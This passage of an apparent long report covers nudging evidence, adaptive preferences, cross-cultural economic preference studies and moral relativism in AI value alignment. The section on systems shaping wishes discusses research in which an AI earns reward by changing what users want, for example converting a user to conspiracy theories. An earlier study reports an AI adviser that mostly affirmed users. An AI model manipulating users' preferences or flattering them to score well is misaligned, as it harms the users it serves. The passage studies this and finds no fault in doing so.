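The title claims a little less than it may seem to, because the evidence favoured neither an effect nor its absence for all nudges together or for structural ones. It did favour the absence of an average effect for nudges in the information, assistance and finance groups. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the overall average was 0.11, with weak evidence of an effect. They also found that effects varied between studies in every group except finance, so some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

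Other critics think the average effect is the wrong measure. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* answers a complaint by Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that the studies are too different to pool. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives an extreme example, a cafeteria study in which larger portions made people eat more, with a recorded effect of 3.08. It also objects that the corrections assume a symmetrical spread of true effects. About 91 percent of the observed effects are positive, so a model that centres the spread near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. Perhaps most nudges have small effects and a few have large ones.

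Replication Index calculates that the positive effects in the corrected model of Maier and colleagues still average 0.26. But even if true effects averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, half would be positive, and those would average about 0.24. A designer benefits from the positive effects only by knowing in advance which nudges will have them.

Much of the dispute about unpublished results does not apply to government trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 trials with 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. The average nudge in academic journals raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication. A message as effective as the average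 government nudge would get about one of the 80 inattentive electricity customers to switch, not the eight assumed in the example.

In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) applied a similar correction to 144 estimates of how well messages, appeals and nudges reduce environmental harm. The average effect fell from 0.093 to 0.000. For the 11 estimates classed as nudges, it fell from 0.352 to 0.169, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether the remaining effect was real. The overall result was also inconclusive when they used only one family of corrections.

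Defaults can be powerful: automatic enrolment at least doubled participation in some retirement plans. But the gentlest methods, informing and reminding people, seem to have the least effect on average. A nudge that worked for pensions may not work for electricity, so a designer should test it there before accepting any loss of the user's freedom.

### Correction on request

Much of the objection to paternalism disappears if people ask for correction. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 150 people in the United States about AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. Of these, 86.6 percent could imagine preferring a system that reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would over an equally accurate one that did not. A clear majority preferred such a system in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting, but few cared how an AI predicts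 the weather.

For self-driving cars and the allocation of donated kidneys, over a quarter of participants thought it essential that the AI decide as they would "with sufficient time and information", and another quarter thought it very desirable. This criterion is close to the standard Thaler and Sunstein propose. More than half also rated "correction for systematic errors or biases" as essential or very desirable, and more than half gave the same ratings to having some way to adjust the AI's reasoning.

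These answers suggest that many people would welcome correction they can inspect and change. But the phrase about biases could refer to the AI's errors as well as the user's. The cases were also hypothetical and mostly concerned decisions that affect others. Someone who wants an unbiased kidney allocation may not want anyone to correct how she spends her own money.

People can also like advice that doesn't change their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 included the human advisers, so about 420 people made donation decisions.

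| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Human | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The evidence that advice made no difference was only weak to moderate, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of a few pounds. Participants nevertheless rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

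This may be because neither kind of adviser pushed very hard. The AI affirmed what the person was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The experiment therefore shows little about what an AI could do if its maker wanted to raise donations.

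Participants also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. A lack of complaints doesn't prove that an assistant isn't manipulating people, because flattery may be the kind of influence they are least likely to resent.

### Wishes shaped by deprivation

A second hypothetical user has her wages paid into her husband's account and tells the assistant that she doesn't need her own. She says the same thing every time, her choices are consistent, and she has no false beliefs about banking. But no woman in her family has ever controlled money, and she may have stopped wanting what she couldn't have. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms it by adjusting to a narrow or unjust set of options.

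Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. If we count only satisfied wishes, keeping the grapes from him does no harm, and Elster thinks this shows that satisfied wishes can't be the measure of justice. He distinguishes the fox's unconscious adjustment from deliberately learning to like what one has. For example, an injured runner who takes up swimming and comes to love it hasn't fooled herself. An assistant would find this distinction hard to apply, because bank records don't show how a wish came about.

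Martha Nussbaum considers what people lack as well as how their wishes formed. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, an Indian labourer who carried bricks for less pay than men and didn't protest, because she thought that was how things were. Nussbaum lists central capabilities, including health, education and control over property. She argues that everyone should have a real opportunity to exercise them, whatever they now say they want, but should be free not to use it. On this view, the second user should be able to open an account, but nobody should make her do so.

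Serene Khader warns against assuming that people in bad conditions can't think for themselves. A woman who hands over her wages might lose her home if she refused, in which case she is choosing sensibly among bad options. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader uses the term "adaptive preferences" only for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. Outsiders who suspect such a preference should work out with the person whether they are right.

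Overruling the second user would be hard paternalism, since her choice is informed and, as far as anyone can tell, voluntary. Simply obeying her might help keep her dependent. Khader's approach seems the best of the three for an assistant, because the assistant can offer her an option without deciding what she really wants. It would have to be careful, because a letter from a bank could put her in danger if her husband opened it.

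### Wishes shaped by the system itself

An assistant may also change the preferences people judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about health. She would end up content with a change that would have horrified her at the start.

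To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues use a model in which a person's way of evaluating outcomes can change and the system's actions can change it. At each step, the system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Before he believes in them, seeing one is worth −100 to him. Afterwards, he is a conspiracy theorist and each further one is worth +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the system scores each step by Bob's view at that moment, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

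−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

This is positive whenever H is more than 2, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. Judging everything by his final view is even worse, because then even a system that plans only one step ahead will convert him. Judging by his initial view protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind.

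Respecting someone's initial view can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it isn't a general solution because it encourages clickbait, which pleases people now but loses their trust later.

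Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her view at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Her final view | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Her initial view | She can't change her mind, or ends up in a life she hates |
| The views she would have had without the system | It can't help her views improve beyond that, and may still push her into a life like Derek's |
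| Her view at each moment, with no influence on how her views develop | The system can often do almost nothing |
| Her view of the next step only | Clickbait still pays |
| One view that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it may change her anyway |
| Every view she could come to hold, each of which must find the system no worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only thing that passes |

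Designers can't choose between them on mathematical grounds, because the same numbers can describe a different situation. If Bob dislikes his first vegetables and later loves them, the system's influence looks like good parenting. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are legitimate.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems will change what people want, and propose five limits on how they do it:

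- inner coherence: the system may create only so much conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values
- reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened
- bounded influence: her preferences may differ only so much from what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention
- epistemic integrity: her factual errors must not, on average, get worse
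- empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open

Bob approves of conspiracy theories once he believes them, so reflective endorsement alone wouldn't protect him. Epistemic integrity would protect him if the theories are false and the system can tell that they are.

Under the formula for bounded influence, the system measures at each time the gap between the preferences it expects the user to have and those it would expect under the baseline. Each gap must stay below one limit, and the sum of the gaps must not exceed another. Suppose the user would want to save $200 a month without the assistant, but with its encouragement wants to save $220, then $240, then $260. The gaps are $20, $40 and $60, which add up to $120. With limits of $50 for each gap and $150 for the sum, the assistant breaks the first limit in the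 third month. Kanwal and Tran describe that limit as a restriction on speed, but the formula restricts the size of the gap, however slowly it grew. A lasting change also adds to the sum every month, even if the user is glad of it.

They leave others to choose the limits and the baseline, and they acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Such a limit would protect the second user from manipulation, but it would also preserve the effects of her upbringing.

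A cautious designer could let the system influence what a person wants only if she agreed beforehand, knowing what was likely to happen, and still approved afterwards. Bob's conversion fails this test because he would have refused, and Derek's career fails it because he comes to regret it. Helping a user to want fewer new clothes passes if she asked for the help and is pleased with the result. Under this rule, the assistant could not try to change the second user's wishes without her consent, even if she would later have been grateful, but it could still tell her in private how to open an account.

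## How much do choices and values differ between cultures?

An assistant that switches customers to a new supplier by default relies on a guess about what most customers would want. If its designer studied customers in Ohio and sells the assistant in Kenya, the guess may be wrong for most of its users. Researchers have run the same games and asked the same questions in many countries to find out how well a guess based on one country holds in others. People differ a good deal in how they share money and in how willing they are to wait for it or take risks with it, but some habits of choice appear almost everywhere.

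### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a researcher gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money to divide with another, the responder. The proposer offers a share. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. They play once and never learn each other's identity. If both cared only about money, and each knew this about the other, the responder would accept any positive amount, so the proposer would offer the smallest amount possible.

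University students don't play this way. On average they offer 40 to 45 percent, and responders refuse an offer of 20 percent about half the time. But nearly all the early experiments used students, so nobody knew how other people would play. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) describes how twelve field researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. The sum was usually worth one or two days' wages, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't seem to understand the rules.

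A longer account, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, covers 564 pairs of players. Seven of the societies show the range:

| Society | Average offer | Refusals of any offer | Refusals of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
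| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |

The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered even more, 57 percent on average. The smallest possible offer was not common in any society. But in about half of the societies, responders behaved roughly as the selfish model predicts, although in some of these hardly anyone had a low offer to refuse.

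The experimenters' methods varied slightly between places, but this probably doesn't explain the differences. One researcher used identical instructions with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and students in Los Angeles, and the average offers were 26, 34 and 48 percent respectively. Offers were higher in societies whose members bought and sold more in markets and depended more on working with people outside the family. In the 2001 analysis, these two factors explained 68 percent of the variation between the groups' averages, but that figure comes from fewer than twenty groups and relies on the researchers' own rankings of them.

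### When is refusing money a mistake?

Suppose the sum is $100 and the proposer offers $20. A responder who refuses gives up $20, which is an error if money is all she cares about. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people also dislike having less than others. If she gets x and the proposer gets a larger amount y, the deal is worth

x − α(y − x)

to her, where α is how much she minds each dollar by which she falls behind. The offer of $20 is worth 20 − 60α, which is less than nothing if α is above 1/3. Someone with an α of 1/2 does better by her own standards if she refuses, and she breaks no axiom. When researchers in rich countries interview people who have refused an offer, Henrich and colleagues report, those people typically don't say that they made an error. They say that they had other goals besides money.

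The Au and Gnau are more puzzling, because they refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused low ones. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a responder who gets $60 while the proposer keeps $40 values the deal at 60 − 20β, where β is how much she minds each dollar she is ahead. She would refuse only if β were above 3, meaning that being a dollar ahead bothered her more than gaining three dollars pleased her. Local custom explains the refusals better. In these societies, anyone who accepts a gift, even one she didn't ask for, must repay it when the giver chooses, and a large gift makes her the giver's subordinate.

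The custom makes the refusals understandable, but they may still have been errors. The players were anonymous, so no proposer could have demanded repayment later. A responder who gave up the money to avoid a debt was therefore mistaken, but one who refused because she finds it shameful to accept a large gift did not make that mistake. Interviews after the game might have shown which reason responders had, but the researchers held none with the Au or the Gnau. Henrich and colleagues suspect that people faced with a strange game look for the familiar situation it most resembles and do what is proper there, which is compatible with either reason.

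### Standards fitted to a narrow sample

In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Henrich and the psychologists Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan objected that their colleagues draw conclusions about humans in general from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Western industrialised countries had about 12 percent of the world's population but supplied 96 percent of the participants in studies in leading psychology journals. People in WEIRD societies may also be unusual. In one illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one line look longer. American students needed the shorter-looking line to be about a fifth longer before the two seemed equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari hardly saw the illusion.

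This objection is much stronger against standards based on what is normal than against standards like transitivity. Transitivity wasn't derived from a survey of students, so the arguments for and against it are the same for a Hadza hunter as for an undergraduate. But a program that learned from students what a reasonable offer looks like would flag the typical Machiguenga offer as stingy and the typical Lamalera offer as careless. A budgeting assistant that questions unusual spending works in much the same way, and so may a language model whose human raters come from only a few countries.

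Fehr and Schmidt's theory modifies the selfish model but has the same weakness. Economists added a dislike of inequality because it explained how students behaved. The theory accounts for resentment of a small share, which students feel, but not for the burden of receiving a large gift.

### Biases that recur

If the familiar biases were specific to WEIRD people, they should be weaker in other populations. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) holds that people judge outcomes as gains and losses relative to their current position, and give extra weight to certainty and to small probabilities. Their evidence came from students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages.

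One pair of questions tests the independence axiom. The first offers a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. The second divides both chances by four, so the choice is between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000. In 1979, most people chose the sure 3,000 in the first question but the chance of 4,000 in the second. In the new study, most again chose the sure 3,000, but participants split almost evenly on the second question. The shift toward the larger prize was smaller than in 1979, but it appeared in every country.

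The original result appeared in 94 percent of the questions and in 12 of 13 comparisons between pairs of questions. Ten of the comparisons replicated in all 19 countries. The results were weakest for the reflection effect, people's tendency to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. One of the comparisons that tested it gave the expected result in only 16 percent of countries. Effects were smaller than in 1979 in 77 percent of cases, so a designer who relied on the original figures would overestimate how biased people are.

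This is good evidence that the biases aren't peculiar to Americans or Israelis. It is weaker evidence that they are universal, because 14 of the 19 countries are in Europe, none is in Africa, and two-thirds of the participants had been to university.

A broader study, *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri et al., 2022), tested patience in 13,629 people in 61 countries. Most earlier research on the subject had used Western participants, according to a post of the same title by the study's team. The researchers measured how steeply people discount later payments and looked for five anomalies, patterns that someone who discounts at a constant rate wouldn't show. In one, people demand more to put off a payment than they would give up to bring the same payment forward. The anomalies appeared at consistent rates across the sample, and people on lower incomes were not significantly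 more prone to them.

People in different cultures can make the same mistake even when their attitudes to risk differ. In *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anlló, Bavard and colleagues had 561 people learn by trial and error which symbols on a screen gave the most points. In a simplified version of the task, one symbol gives 1 point and always appears beside one that gives nothing, while another gives 2 points and always appears beside one that gives 10. When people later choose between the 1-point and 2-point symbols, many take the 1-point symbol because it used to be the better of its pair. This is a clear mistake, since more points meant more reward, and it occurred in all 11 countries. When the same people chose between lotteries described in words and numbers, their caution differed from country to country. Anlló and colleagues conclude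 that choices based on descriptions are "more permeable to cultural factors".

A bias that appears everywhere isn't necessarily an error. If people in every country dislike giving up a sure thing, they could share a mistake or a preference, and finding the pattern in more countries doesn't help us tell which.

### Patience, risk and trust in 76 countries

The largest survey of such attitudes, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), covered 80,000 people in countries with about 90 percent of the world's population. It used representative samples of about 1,000 people in most countries. To measure patience, interviewers asked each person to make five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months, with amounts scaled to local incomes, and to rate their own willingness to wait. The questions on risk were similar. To measure trust,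 interviewers asked how far people assume that others have only the best intentions.

The table shows how far each region's average lies from the world average, in standard deviations.

| Region | Patience | Risk taking | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada and Australia | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Western Europe | 0.49 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| South and East Asia | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
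| North Africa and the Middle East | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.16 | 0.34 | −0.33 |
| South America | −0.21 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

The widest gap in the table is in patience, where the first region and the last, South America, differ by 0.94 standard deviations. If answers within each region follow a bell curve with the spread typical of a single country, a random person from the first region would be more patient than a random South American about three times in four.

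The trust column gives designers a reason to be cautious about attributing all of these differences to culture. Falk and colleagues point out that trust is at least partly a belief. A woman who distrusts strangers because her city is full of swindlers may value honesty and friendship as much as a trusting Canadian does.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of moral judgments across cultures is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues launched in 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups the car should kill. The groups differed in ways such as size, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether the people were crossing legally. In 2018, the researchers reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

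Visitors most strongly favoured sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their average answers were, and found three clusters:

- a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
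- a Southern cluster of Latin America together with France and some places with French influence

The preference for the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets than the others did. All three clusters favoured pedestrians who obeyed the law to about the same extent.

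The sample was very large but self-selected. Most visitors were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and all of them needed internet access and an interest in the puzzle. A larger sample of the same kind of visitor would not correct this bias. Visitors from countries where few people are online may resemble visitors from other countries more than they resemble their own neighbours, which would hide some differences between countries. The clusters are also partly a product of the method, since an algorithm that sorts countries by similarity will produce groups even if the differences between countries are gradual.

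The website's format also mattered, because visitors had to choose which group the car would kill. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say in 2020 that the car should treat both groups equally, most people chose that option for features such as sex and status. Some of the preference the website recorded for women or executives may therefore have come from forcing people to choose.

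### Values, circumstances or a misread question

People in two countries may answer differently because they want different things, or because they want the same things but live in different conditions or understood the question differently. Columbia University's press release on the discounting study, *Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World*, gives the example of a choice between $500 today and $550 in 12 months. Suppose a woman cares equally about what she can buy now and next year.

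| Her circumstances | What the $550 is worth today | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stable prices, reliable payer, no debts | $550 | Wait |
| Prices rise by 20% a year | $550 / 1.2 = $458 | $500 now |
| A 15% chance that the payer disappears | 0.85 × $550 = $468 | $500 now |
| She owes money at 30% interest | $550 / 1.3 = $423 | $500 now |

She is equally patient in every row. If an assistant treated her choice in the second row as a lapse of self-control, it might lock her money in an account that pays 10 percent and leave her worse off. If it treated the choice as a settled preference for spending, it might never show her an account that pays more than inflation, even though she would be glad to have one.

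There is fairly good evidence that circumstances matter. In the 61-country study, greater inequality, higher inflation and worse financial conditions went with more extreme or inconsistent long-term choices. According to the press release, people with more resources of their own were also less likely to prefer immediate payment. These correlations don't prove that insecurity causes impatience, but the arithmetic shows why it might appear to, even if nobody's values changed.

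Circumstances probably don't explain all the differences between countries. Falk and colleagues told people to assume there would be no inflation, and still found large gaps in patience. But someone who has lived through years of rising prices may not be able to ignore inflation just because an interviewer asks her to. People in richer countries are also more patient, which could be because patient people save and invest more or because wealth makes it easier to wait.

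Misunderstanding is hard to rule out, because a person can follow every rule of a game and still take it for something else. In another game that Henrich and colleagues used, players can pay into a common pool, which the researcher enlarges and divides equally among them. The Orma of Kenya quickly named it after the *harambee*, a village collection for schools and roads, and contributed 58 percent of their money on average. This is better evidence of how the Orma treat a village collection than of how they would treat a common pool that didn't remind them of anything familiar.

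Survey questions have the same problem. In a 22-country pilot, Falk and colleagues asked about punishing unfair behaviour. Some respondents were confused because the question didn't say who had been treated unfairly, so the researchers split it in two. Even questions that everyone understands may not measure the same trait. The World Values Survey asks whether thrift is an important quality for children to learn, and countries' answers have almost no correlation (0.09) with patience in Falk and colleagues' data. An older index of "long-term orientation" by the psychologist Geert Hofstede has a higher correlation (0.44), but it rates Asian and Eastern European countries as considerably more patient than Falk and colleagues' data do, and Western European countries as less patient. A company that used a published culture score to adapt its assistant to each country would treat the same customers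 differently depending on which score it picked.

A designer can sometimes tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. If the woman in the second row of the table waits once the payment rises with prices, she was impatient because of inflation. If she still takes the $500, and can explain in her own words what she is turning down, the case for a difference in values is much stronger.

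### Differences within countries

These averages hide how much people in the same country differ. In the survey of 76 countries, differences between countries accounted for only 13.5 percent of the variation in patience, 9.0 percent in risk taking and 8.2 percent in trust. Careless or hasty answers exaggerate the variation within countries, but correcting for them still leaves most of the variation there. Falk and colleagues calculate that, on a very pessimistic assumption about the quality of the answers, the share between countries would roughly triple, to about 40 percent for patience. In the ultimatum game, too, a player's society accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers.

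Patterns between countries may be the opposite of patterns within them. 190researchblog's *The Cultural Geography of Choice* summarises a paper by Anke Becker and colleagues, who found that richer people within a country often take more risks, while people in more developed countries often take fewer on average. A system based only on the second pattern might steer its wealthiest users towards cautious investments that many of them don't want.

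An assistant can't predict a user's patience well from her country. Nationality accounts for 13.5 percent of the variation in patience, so knowing hers would reduce the typical error of a guess by about 7 percent (√(1 − 0.135) ≈ 0.93). Asking her a single question about patience would help more. When people answer such a question twice, their answers typically have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, so the first answer accounts for 25 to 36 percent of the variation in the second, roughly two to three times as much as nationality does.

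## Which cultural values may a system decline to follow?

Suppose a designer has ruled out inflation, distrust and misunderstood questions, and a difference in values remains. In one country, most people think a grown son should support his parents before he saves for himself. In another, many think a self-driving car should protect an executive before a homeless man. A system sold in both countries can follow the local value or decline to. (Declining needn't mean stopping anyone. If an assistant won't make a payment, the user can still make it herself.)

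Cultural values are often about what people owe each other, so a system that follows one may harm someone other than the person who holds it. Arguments about paternalism don't settle which values a system may decline to follow, because they concern people who may harm themselves.

### What disagreement proves

When cultures disagree about right and wrong, some of them may be mistaken, just as some people are wrong when they disagree about whether the Earth is more than 4,000 years old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses this comparison to explain moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or does. If realists are right, someone who thinks eating meat is wrong and someone who thinks it isn't can't both be correct.

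The philosopher John Mackie didn't believe in moral facts, but he accepted that disagreement alone doesn't disprove them. He argued that different ways of life explain differences between moral codes better than distorted perceptions of objective values do. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this explanation is compatible with moral facts. Someone who approves of monogamy out of habit might still be right or wrong about it.

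Moral realists explain many disagreements without giving up the idea of moral truth. Two people may disagree about the death penalty only because one of them believes it deters murder. Self-interest may stop a man from seeing that his own conduct is wrong. Two societies may share a moral principle but judge polygamy differently because they live in different conditions.

The harder cases are disagreements that would persist even if everyone knew the facts and reasoned well. One candidate is the "culture of honour" that permits harsh responses to minor insults, which the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett used to explain some of the violence among white people in the American South. They traced it to settlers descended from herders, for whom a fierce reputation deterred cattle thieves. John Doris and colleagues argue that ignorance of the facts doesn't plausibly explain this difference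 between South and North, but a moral realist can reply that one side hasn't thought hard enough about its principles. Enoch's *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* concludes that some arguments from disagreement clearly fail and that others challenge realism without refuting it.

An apparent conflict of values may be a disagreement about facts. If a father won't let his daughter have a bank account because he believes her savings would cost the family its housing benefit, he and the system's designer may have the same values. The assistant should check the benefit rules before anyone blames his culture.

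### Realism, relativism and pluralism

If moral realism is true, a whole culture can hold mistaken values, as slave-owning societies did, and a system may have good reason not to follow them. But a designer can't tell from realism alone which culture is mistaken, and it could be the designer's own.

Relativists hold that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example that "polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Whether this means a system should adopt local standards depends on whose standards apply. The more common kind of relativist applies the standards of the person making the judgment, so a designer in California who condemns a Kenyan custom by Californian standards makes no mistake. Another version applies the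 standards of the people being judged, which suits a global product better. But a Kenyan Catholic who practises law in Ohio belongs to several groups, and this version doesn't specify which group's standards the system should use.

Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas, rejected the label of relativist and called his own view pluralism. He thought that some values are universal and that many others, such as liberty and equality or justice and mercy, are objectively good but conflict with each other. There is no common scale for weighing one against the other. So one culture may put family duty above personal freedom, another may do the reverse, and both may be responding to something of value. A system could follow each culture's ranking within its own community, but it would have no such reason to follow a custom that serves nothing of value.

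If nobody can rationally resolve these conflicts, Berlin may have conceded more to relativism than he admitted. The philosopher David Wong accepts a limited relativism, in which more than one morality can be true, but any true morality has to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish, given what human beings are like. Within these limits, cultures can rank family, freedom and fairness in many ways. Wong's account of how far cultures can reasonably differ is plausible, but it is too broad to determine what a program should do.

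### From relativism to tolerance

Relativism appeals to many people because it seems to support tolerance. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show that one culture's values are better than another's. It seems easy to conclude from this that no culture should interfere with another.

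The claim that people ought to be tolerant is itself a moral judgment. If moral judgments are true only relative to a society's standards, this one may be true in the Netherlands and false in an empire whose standards require it to convert its neighbours. A relativist can't tell the empire it is mistaken. She could say that tolerance is the one moral truth that holds everywhere, but she would need to explain the exception.

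Tilley (1994), in *Cultural Relativism and Tolerance*, argues that philosophers' usual objection to inferring tolerance from relativism is unsound. Even if he is right, relativists still need a positive argument for tolerance. Wong offered one in 1984, based on the principle that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Suppose another society restricts its press for the good of the community. If relativism is true, we may have no argument for a free press that its members have any reason to accept, so under the principle we should leave them alone. Relativism thus extends the principle to more cases. But the principle already required tolerance, and the argument gives a society that rejects the principle no reason to be tolerant.

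A designer who asks "who are we to judge?" is taking a moral position and has to defend it like any other. Deferring to a user's culture also doesn't settle the matter when that culture is intolerant. If a landlord asks an assistant to turn away tenants of another religion, deferring to his customs means siding with him against the tenants, who have customs of their own.

### Agreement without a shared morality

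In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), DeepMind researcher Iason Gabriel proposes that designers look for principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. Even someone who had found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reason, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it.

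The idea of an overlapping consensus comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In such a consensus, people agree on principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons, and nobody has to accept anyone else's reasons. For example, a Muslim may want an assistant to be honest about fees because God forbids cheating, a Kantian because deceiving people treats them as mere means, and a shopkeeper because trust is good for business.

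Gabriel thinks that seeking a consensus on values separately in each country isn't enough, because a society may widely support an oppressive practice, groups with different moralities come into conflict, and advanced AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide by country. Many theorists think that a global consensus on human rights already exists, and Gabriel sees much to recommend in AI that respects these rights. Philosophers have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. A system could adapt to local values but never help anyone violate a basic right.

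A minimum standard based on human rights could include few rights or many. Most people agree on rights against violence, but these leave most questions open. Rights to food, shelter or education would give a system more guidance but have less support around the world. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a budgeting assistant.

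Critics also suspect that the floor is parochial. Gabriel cites a review of 84 ethical codes for AI, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But companies had written the largest share of the codes, Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America had contributed little, and the codes used the same words for different ideas. Some people who endorse "fairness" mean only that a system should apply the same rules to everyone, while others also care who ends up better off. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that if we call a language model unbiased because it consistently invokes rights and inclusion, we may be treating one historical morality as the neutral standard for all the others.

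This objection is serious against a long list of rights written by a few companies, but weaker against a short list. Where an idea came from doesn't determine who has reason to accept it. A prisoner in any country has reason to want a right not to be tortured, whoever first wrote it down. A better test of a principle is whether the people who would live under it accept it after a real chance to object.

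Even that test depends on a moral premise. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) holds that a global consensus has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion, and that its legitimacy depends on first recognising people's right to take part. Someone who thinks women or foreigners should have no say will reject the discussion before it begins. A designer has to defend the right to take part directly, rather than by consensus, because it determines whose agreement counts.

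Rawls's other device, the veil of ignorance, is meant to avoid the problem of who takes part. We ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society or moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want opportunities for human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. But the economist John Harsanyi used a similar device and concluded that people would maximise average welfare, because he assumed they would treat every position as equally likely to be theirs. Even behind the veil, the principles people choose depend on how they feel about risk.

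### Standards fitted to a role

Agreement may be easier to reach about one kind of system than about AI in general, because people can settle how a car should behave at a crossing without agreeing on what makes a life good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each system follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. An assistant should admit when it doesn't know what its user values, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others directly.

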